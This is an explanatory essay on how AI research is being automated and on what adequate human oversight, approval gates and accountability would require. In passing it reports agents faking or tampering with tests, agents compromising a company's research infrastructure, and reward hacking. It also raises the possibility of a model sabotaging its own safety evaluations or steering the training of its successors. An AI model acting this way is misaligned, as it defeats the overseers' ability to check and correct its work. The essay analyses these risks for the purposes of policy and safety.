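# Human Oversight of Automated AI Research: Adequate Supervision and Accountability

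## How AI research is automated and what human supervision means

In automated AI research, AI systems carry out parts of AI research and engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Researchers at two leading AI companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), already hand much of their daily work to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and start other agents without a person typing each command. An overseer is a person whose job is to understand what these systems do in research and to approve, correct or stop it. People disagree about whether companies should have to employ overseers, what would make their supervision adequate, and who should be held accountable when it fails. The answers depend on how much of the work AI systems now do and how much of it people still follow.

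If the trend continues far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own more capable successor without human involvement. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which includes internal company figures, says Anthropic has not reached that point. OpenAI has not reached it either, but its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announces that the company now has an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

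### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI systems have taken over much more of the work in the middle two stages than in the first and last.

Humans still make most decisions about what to work on. When OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of task, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic has tested Claude on a small version of this job. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what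 they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. But the human had chosen badly at these moments. On 127 others, where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore looks useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is going astray, but not as a replacement for one who is on track.

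Designing an experiment means turning an idea into code and datasets. Agents now write most of the code, and they can also design the experiments when someone has set the goal. In one Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment themselves.

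Running experiments involves spreading them over many machines, watching for failures and fixing what breaks. OpenAI's researchers now take so many of these troubles to agents that one team, which used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, has stopped holding them. Agents are also very good at making a given experiment run faster. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the largest speed-up that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. (The multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models is worth more than the 52.)

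In the last stage, analysis, AI systems draw the charts and find patterns across runs, but people still decide which results to trust. The safety project above shows why someone has to, because the agents' striking result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

### What the companies' figures count

The best-known figure is Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, which Anthropic put at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines that reach production. Company leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code is auto-generated, not typed by a human. Neither figure measures how much of the thinking Claude does or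 how closely anyone read the code.

Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the code's quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects this is also too high. There is reason to discount such polls. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

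Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and predicted that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The quoted remark does not define "leading", and Anthropic does not say what share of its research Claude leads. Anthropic does distinguish three levels of responsibility: executing a task that someone else specified, finding one's own way to a goal, and deciding which problems deserve work. Claude is strong at the second. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company still sees large gaps at the third level, which is what most people would mean by leading research.

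OpenAI measures how long agents run instead of how much code they write. As of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Until June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The human total covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the data cover most but not all use of agents. The ratio compares working time and does not show that agents do three quarters of the research, since an agent can spend eight hours on something useless or do in one hour what takes a person a week.

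OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November, gave newer figures and described the agents' performance as uneven. They now finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) breaks down that average, reporting that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. Agents that finish fewer than half of such tasks on their own still need a supervisor who knows which tasks they are likely to fail.

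### METR's estimate of the acceleration

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI improves as a result. The closest to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

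The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tasks mostly have clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case. METR does not take payment for this work, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In support of the estimate, Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The doubling seems more likely right than wrong, with a wide margin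 of error.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning; she is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of growth. If computing grows no faster than before and the total rate doubles, efficiency has to grow three times as fast (half of 3 plus half of 1 makes 2). Cotra puts the plausible range at two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments, and experiments use computing power too. If the two matter equally, in the sense that

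progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments),

then tripling progress with the same computing takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adds something for the fact that the easy discoveries go first, and lands on roughly tenfold, with great uncertainty.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a reason to lower this estimate a little. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that part required no extra labour. Even a multiplier of four or five would matter a great deal for supervision, because a person who checks research at the pace of 2024 would be following only a quarter or a fifth of it.

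Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger for this situation, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

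### Forms of supervision

A routine software upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked an AI agent, Claude, to find out why. According to Anthropic, Claude tried one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. An engineer could supervise such an agent closely or hardly at all.

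With a human in the loop, the agent shows an engineer each command and runs it only if the engineer agrees, so a harmful step cannot go ahead unseen. But an agent that tries sixty settings makes sixty requests, and somewhere around the thirtieth the engineer may well start approving them without reading. Approvals given this way protect against very little, even though the process looks the same.

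With a human on the loop, the agent works on its own while the engineer watches its commands and logs and can halt it at any time. The agent keeps most of its speed, but the engineer has to notice a bad step in time to stop it. If the agent restarts a colleague's job and wipes out a week of training, the log will show the mistake only after the training is lost.

An engineer who manages by exception sets limits in advance and hears from the agent only when it reaches one. For example, the agent may restart its own test jobs, but must stop and ask before it touches another team's jobs or changes a shared setting. This lets one person run many agents, which is increasingly common. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. One person probably cannot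 read three streams of commands carefully. The method's weakness is that the list of limits may be incomplete. If the agent stops jobs from crashing by switching off a safety check, and nobody put safety checks on the list, the engineer hears only that the jobs are running again.

Teams can combine these, for example by letting the agent search for the fault alone but requiring a named person or body to approve the fix before it enters the shared codebase (an approval gate). Current practice at OpenAI seems to involve a fair amount of human steering. OpenAI reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one intervention. The count does not distinguish between an engineer stopping something dangerous and one offering a hint.

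### The oversight gap

Whether any of these arrangements amounts to oversight depends on what the person understands. According to Chan and colleagues, someone has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Both are necessary, so the engineer who approves the sixtieth command without reading it lacks oversight despite having the power to refuse. Someone who follows every step but cannot stop the agent lacks it too.

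The same paper distinguishes three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much an organisation could provide, given its people's expertise, time and tools. Oversight achieved is how much it actually provides, which may be less because oversight costs money and people neglect it. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

A hypothetical example shows why capacity needs its own term, separate from the oversight a team actually does. Suppose a team's agents produce 100 changes a week and each needs half an hour of competent review, so demand is 50 hours. The team's qualified people could spare 40 hours, but with a deadline coming they spend only 20, leaving a gap of 30. Hiring another reviewer might supply the 10 hours the team lacked, but it would not address the 20 hours the team had and chose to spend on something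 else. Hours are a crude unit, since a person can spend half an hour on a change and understand none of it. Chan and colleagues examine only what raises or lowers demand, not how much oversight is enough in absolute terms, because people weigh safety against cost and speed differently.

Automation can narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs of their work, often including written reasoning, which makes that work easier to audit than a human colleague's. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would accept. AI systems can help with the checking, and as they improve they may make fewer mistakes than people and need less checking themselves. They also free up researchers' time. A company can use a day saved on debugging for careful review, or to build the next model sooner, which increases the need for oversight again.

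The companies' own accounts give some evidence that it can also widen the gap. Agents produce more code and run more experiments per day than people do, and all of it may need checking. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. People who no longer do the work by hand can also lose the detailed knowledge they need to catch errors. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Agents also fail in ways that require more supervision than a human colleague would need. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that its training runs depended on and restored it only with significant new restrictions.

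Two further pressures in Chan and colleagues' analysis are harder to observe from outside. If each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision to train one carries higher stakes and deserves more scrutiny, but people have less time to give it. And if companies come to need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making those decisions with few colleagues in a position to object. There is still little data on how the two sides balance, so the paper proposes metrics for companies to track.

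## Arguments for and against requiring a human overseer

The oversight gap measures a shortage of understanding and control. Better machine checks or a slower pace of research would shrink it too, so a gap does not by itself show that a company needs human overseers. The debate over requiring "a human overseer" is also needlessly hard to follow because people use the term to mean three different things.

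Suppose an agent proposes a change to how a company trains its next model. One rule might require a human to be present and click "approve" before the change goes in. A stricter rule might require a human to understand the change well enough to explain what it does and why the company wants it. Another might require that a human have both the authority and the technical means to halt the training run in time.

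A company can meet one of these demands and fail another. An engineer who approves commands without reading them is present but doesn't understand what the agents are doing. An executive with a switch that shuts down every agent can stop the work, but won't know when to. Oversight requires both understanding and control, and presence is mostly useful as a way of getting them.

Presence is also the easiest of the three to report. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development as of August. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the definition used for this estimate in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that a person can do all of that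 without understanding the work. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### The case for a requirement

The most practical argument concerns mistakes that outlive the experiment they came from. Bodkin and colleagues make it roughly as follows:

1. Research agents sometimes produce flawed work. They leave a task half finished, fake a passing test, or carry out an instruction that a person wrote badly.
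2. Researchers who do not read the work closely are less likely to notice.
3. Some of these flaws end up in a trained model. Removing them then means retraining it, and the company may never detect them at all.
4. So somebody has to understand the work before it reaches a model.

An agent might write a filter for training data that wrongly throws out most examples in which an assistant admits a mistake. Fixing the filter takes a minute, but the company has to retrain any model that learned from the filtered data. If nobody suspects the filter, nobody will know why the model has become so reluctant to admit mistakes. Retraining can be very expensive. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, puts the cost of the first stage of training for the largest new models at plausibly a billion dollars. Anthropic itself raises a worse possibility, that the rare misbehaviour of today's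 models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood each time.

The best reply is that the premises show only that someone or something should catch flaws before training. If a machine reviewer catches more of them, that is a reason to use the machine. Requiring a human depends on the further premise that people catch at least some flaws that machines miss, which is probably true today but could stop being true.

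Another argument for requiring a human overseer concerns who has the right to decide. An AI system as capable as its makers, or more so, could affect everyone, perhaps irreversibly. People can legitimately agree to take that risk, but an AI system building its own successor can't agree on their behalf, because nobody has given it the authority to do so. On this view, no successor should be built without human consent.

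The best-known rule of this kind comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants agreed on a list of red lines. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) allows an AI system to make copies or better versions of itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Participants at a follow-up meeting in Venice that September, described in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), worked on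 how to enforce the red lines.

The argument from consent is one reading of the rule, which the signatories themselves justified by the risk of catastrophe. The rule also doesn't specify whose approval counts. One employee's sign-off on a training run would seem to satisfy it, but approval inside a company is clearly far from consent by the people affected. Piper thinks the public does not know that the companies plan to hand AI research over to AI, and is convinced that people would try to stop it if they knew, though she cites no polling for this.

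Approval may also mean little once people cannot follow the work. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, rejecting a superhuman system's case for building an even more capable one will be much harder. At the extreme, he thinks, asking for human approval would be like asking your dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has preferences about dinner and the park, but they don't help answer that question.

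Bodkin and colleagues accept that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and conclude that a company must maintain comprehension to honour the Beijing rule. This stricter rule works as long as people can understand the research. If Conitzer's extreme case arrives, it becomes a ban, which some supporters of the red line would presumably welcome.

The same three authors argue that a person must be accountable for each piece of research. When a model harms people, they need someone who has to explain what happened and put it right. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it cannot pay damages or lose its job. The authors would therefore hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results responsible for all of it, however much of it an AI system did.

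Naming a human overseer guarantees only that there will be someone to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and that a badly drafted law can make the person a scapegoat. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that many parties help build and run an agent, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible. Bodkin and colleagues try to address this by making the whole team responsible for understanding the work and directing the consequences at the organisation. I think this is the right kind of answer, but it concedes that naming one overseer is not enough to secure accountability.

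A person can fairly be held accountable for research only if they understood it and could have stopped it, so accountability is not an argument for a rule that merely requires someone to be present.

The last argument for requiring a human overseer is that nobody has shown AI review to be safe on its own. Bodkin and colleagues would keep human oversight mandatory until someone produces a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that relying on an AI overseer is circular, because the overseer must be reliable and aligned (pursuing the goals its makers intended), and alignment researchers are still trying to learn how to build such a system. Conitzer raises a similar objection to handing over alignment research itself. Building the system that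 takes over would be the last alignment work people ever did, and he doubts they could do it well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong.

It is not even clear what a convincing demonstration would look like. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions as varied as fixing cybersecurity weaknesses, making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. Conitzer attributes this variety to the members picturing quite different futures.

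A defender of AI review can answer that nobody has shown that human review makes automated research safe either. This is a fair point. The argument supports caution about removing a safeguard before its replacement works, but it cannot establish that people are good reviewers. IDAIS likewise places the burden of proof on developers, asking them to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines.

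### Plans to automate research without human inspection

Several groups want to take people out of the AI research process. Bodkin and colleagues describe an agenda by Lu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, for automating AI research from end to end without human inspection. They also describe Recursive, a start-up devoted to self-improving AI, which uses automated review to catch reward hacking (when a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure). According to Bodkin and colleagues, both groups acknowledge that achieving safety is an open research problem.

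Clune, one of Recursive's founders, explains his reasons at more length in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and believes these benefits outweigh the dangers. He also thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be the ones working on it. He concedes there are "real risks", and he has co-written papers warning that open-ended algorithms can surprise their makers. He promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and scale up its efforts as needed, but he does not promise that a person will approve or understand each step. His argument from inevitability is also weaker than it looks, because even if someone is bound to build the technology, it doesn't follow that they are bound to build it without overseers.

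Cost is another motive. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a September 2026 paper by researchers in China about "the last AI built by humans". The researchers sort systems into five levels of self-improvement, starting with development that people largely lead. They hope the higher levels will help with the rising cost of building advanced models.

The largest companies are heading in the same direction, though they still describe a role for people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a passage quoted by Piper that as the systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret". According to Lermen, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In its essay, Anthropic lists how alignment would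 get solved in such a future among the things it is least certain about.

Outside researchers disagree about how alarming automated AI research is. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes that for years people have used each generation of models to help build the next. These views are compatible, since Thickstun is describing models that assist people and Aguirre is objecting to the removal of people. People who are trying to automate AI research admit that they do not yet know how to make it safe. That admission matters more here than either remark, because it is the main premise of the argument against relying on AI review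 alone.

### The case against a requirement

Anthropic has found that human code review slows down the rest of its work. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and agents make everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only five times as fast. Any further gain has to come from reviewing faster or reviewing less.

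Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, would write roughly 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through roughly 10⁸ words a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read, and if computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, that ratio would reach about a million after four years. These are rough guesses, and nobody needs to read everything, just as a professor does not need to hear a doctoral student's every thought. But even if only one token in a hundred mattered, the agents would still write about 100 times as much important text as the researchers could read at the initial ratio. A rule that people must read everything is therefore unworkable at this scale, and a practical rule has to specify which parts they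 must understand.

Opponents of a requirement can add that it would delay safety research too. Clune argues that self-improving methods can make AI safer, because they can find a model's failures automatically and help to patch them. If a person has to check every step, it takes longer to find those failures. The agents in Anthropic's AI safety project, for example, would have worked more slowly if a person had had to approve each experiment.

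Lermen also offers the best reply, arguing that automation speeds up capability research more than alignment research because capability gains are easier to score. A coding benchmark shows at once whether an agent has improved, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest when it detects no monitoring. If he is right, restricting automation would slow capability work more than safety work. A company could also let safety experiments run with lighter review as long as it keeps their results out of the models it uses.

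Human involvement may not slow progress overall. According to *Self-Improving AI* (2025), people and AI systems working together will reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI improving itself alone, because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself without people. The claim about speed dates from December 2025 and is probably more outdated than the claim about safety. But Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a similar judgement from June 2026 by Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. In his view, people still have to choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

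One argument against requiring human overseers is that, although they are useful, they slow down the careful companies that use them. Careless companies that skip oversight then catch up or take the lead, which leaves the most advanced systems with the people least likely to supervise them. Anthropic makes this argument about slowdowns in general, warning that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe.

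Conitzer's game theory helps show when this reasoning holds. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and each process that either player starts does expected damage *r* to both. The table gives one player's payoff. In its last row, a second process adds no expected damage, for example because the technology either always ends in disaster or never does.

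| Expected damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the damage is 1/4, each player does better by starting, and both end up better off than if neither had started. At 3/4, each still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race. At 3/2, if the damage adds up, starting makes even a purely self-interested player worse off.

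The last row is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player wants to do whatever the other does. If the other player holds back, holding back is better (0 versus −1/2). If the other player starts, the damage will happen anyway, so it is better to start too and get the benefit (−1/2 versus −3/2). Conitzer compares the players to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, although neither would if they lived there alone. He thinks the truth probably lies between damage that adds up and damage that doesn't.

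His game is about starting recursive self-improvement, but a company deciding whether to drop its overseers to gain speed faces a similar choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to keep overseers needs enforcement, because each company gains by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, each company wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the others to keep theirs, so reliable information about rivals may be enough. In both cases, competition is a strong argument against one company binding itself alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds every company. The main difficulty is checking that companies comply. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

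The argument also depends on how much oversight slows research. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial of their audits, in which outsiders question researchers about their work, would take about 150 hours of a company's staff time, not counting the time to bring the auditors in. That is not much time, but the audits would cover only a sample of the work, and the estimate excludes the hours researchers would need to understand their projects well enough to pass.

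Some critics doubt that human reviewers add much accuracy. They argue that if the purpose of review is to catch flaws, and machines catch more of them, then requiring a human makes the result worse. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But people had already missed every bug in that sample, so the test shows that the machine adds something, not that it reviews better than people do. The comparison also matters less if people and machines make different mistakes, since a company can use both. A stronger form of the objection is that adding a person can worsen the results of a system that worked well without one, and there is evidence for this from outside AI research.

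### The problem of false assurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms, so a nominal overseer can be worse than none.

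Green found three kinds of policy. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and an agency can get around these by adding a person who approves the output without scrutiny. Others let the person override the algorithm, but people tend to do so in the wrong cases. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green draws three requirements from them: the person must be able to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must not rely on it too much. He argues that the evidence is discouraging for each. For example, explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

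*State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* shows how human oversight can give false assurance. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had concerns about a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS, including its errors and biases, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. In Green's view, that discretion could not fix the tool's flaws and mainly made using it seem acceptable. Such oversight policies also shift the blame for any harm from the leaders who chose the system to the relatively powerless people who operate it.

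The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose its managers keep agents away from the code that trains new models because they know agents sometimes tamper with tests. They relent when someone proposes that an engineer approve each change. If the engineer approves 200 changes a day without reading them, the company runs a risk it would otherwise have avoided, and it can blame the engineer if something goes wrong.

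Green's evidence applies only partly to automated research, though, because it concerns people who judge a single prediction at the moment the algorithm makes it. A researcher can often repeat an experiment or test a piece of code, while a judge has no comparable way to check a prediction about a defendant. But the researcher may face far more output, from systems that are much harder to understand. Green would still have people make decisions, but about whether to use an algorithm at all rather than about each of its outputs. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, and wait for public review and approval before going ahead.

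Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take no side on whether a human should make any given decision, partly because they generally disagree with each other about it. They argue that putting a person in the loop creates a hybrid system with its own problems. The person may slow the machine down and add bias to its decisions, while the machine works too fast for the person to exercise any judgement. Lawmakers overlook these problems when they fall into what the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They see that algorithms are fast and consistent but inflexible, and that people are flexible but slow, and expect a combination to have the strengths of both. The paper recommends regulating the whole system, including its design and the organisation around it, as regulators already do for railways and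 nuclear reactors.

They also ask lawmakers to decide what the human is there to do, and they distinguish nine roles, each of which calls for a different kind of requirement. An overseer who is there to correct errors in a training recipe has to understand it. One who is there to keep the system safe in an emergency needs the power to stop it and enough understanding to recognise the emergency. But some roles, such as adding friction (slowing the process down), require only that somebody be present. An approver who catches nothing may still provide the friction a company wants, but if the company tells the public that this approver makes its research safe, it is offering the false assurance that Green describes.

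## Which research decisions need a person's approval

People cannot read everything that agents produce, so a company has to choose which parts they must read. They currently read very little. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's own reports.

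People still make the biggest decisions. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want companies to say which "go/no-go" decisions they will reserve for people. These are decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Their examples include starting a costly training run, scaling up an experiment, releasing a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. The companies have not made clear which of these decisions will stay with people as agents improve. In a November 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it may require "human review and approval of certain decisions", without saying which.

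### Sorting actions into risk tiers

A risk tier is a group of actions that all get the same supervision. To place an action in a tier, a company can ask how much harm a mistake would do (severity), whether someone could undo it (reversibility), how much other work depends on the action (reach), and whether people have seen enough similar actions to know how they usually turn out (novelty).

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion, because a reversible mistake wastes only time and money. In AI research, reversibility depends heavily on timing. For example, a faulty data filter is easy to fix only until a model trains on its output. Judging reversibility therefore means asking both whether the company could undo an action and whether someone would notice a problem before other work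 depends on it.

Novelty matters because an agent's good record is evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. If an agent has repaired 500 broken file paths without trouble, the next repair will probably be fine too, but those repairs are no evidence of how well it will design its first reward for training.

The same paper also considers whether something independent of the agent, such as a deterministic test, can check the result. It considers whether the action touches the training data, the model's weights or the system that does the checking, since a mistake there can hide later mistakes. Finally, it compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an action has to happen within a second, nobody can approve it first, so the company must either accept looser supervision or not automate the action.

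It is safer for a company to base a decision's tier on the worst of these ratings than on their average. A change to a safety test might be two lines long, easy to undo and similar to a hundred earlier changes, so its average rating would be low. But if managers use that test to decide whether a model is safe to release, the change's reach alone should put it in a high tier.

### What supervision each tier needs

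Besides approving actions in advance and managing by exception, people can inspect an agent's results afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists this as another common arrangement. It suits routine actions, where finding a mistake late does little harm. Serious actions need approval beforehand. For actions in between, a person can review each change in a test environment before anything else uses it.

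An approval process also needs a rule for actions that nobody anticipated. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first checks whether an action is on a list of forbidden actions, then whether it is on a list of permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. Reviewing an unlisted action takes someone a few minutes, but permitting it by default could let a serious action through unseen.

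The table applies these ideas to six common research actions. The placements are illustrative, as the companies have not published their own.

| Action | Main consideration | Tier | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix in one team's code | Easy to undo, small reach | Routine | Automated tests, and a person reads a sample |
| Small experiment | Harmless if its computing budget and access are limited | Routine | As above, and the agent stops at the limit |
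| Change to an evaluation | Restoring the old test does not correct decisions already made with the new one | Moderate, or serious if the test informs a release | A person reviews it before anyone uses the results |
| Change to the training process | Later models inherit any mistake | Serious | Written case and two reviewers |
| Start of a large training run | Very expensive, and may produce a more capable system | Serious | Written case, senior approval and agreed stopping points |
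| Internal release of a new model | The model gets access to the company's code and systems | Serious | Senior approval after safety tests |

An action's tier can change with its context. Fixing a bug in a script that draws charts is routine, but fixing one in the code that computes rewards changes the training process. A small experiment can also stop being routine if it grows. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have tools to detect agents that badly misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without authorisation. A company needs tools like these even if it has an approval gate, because an agent could act without requesting approval.

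A model released only inside the company has fewer users than a public one, but it can do things that a public user's copy can't. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could influence the training of its successors or sabotage the tests meant to expose it. If approval comes only before public release, the model may already have had months to do this.

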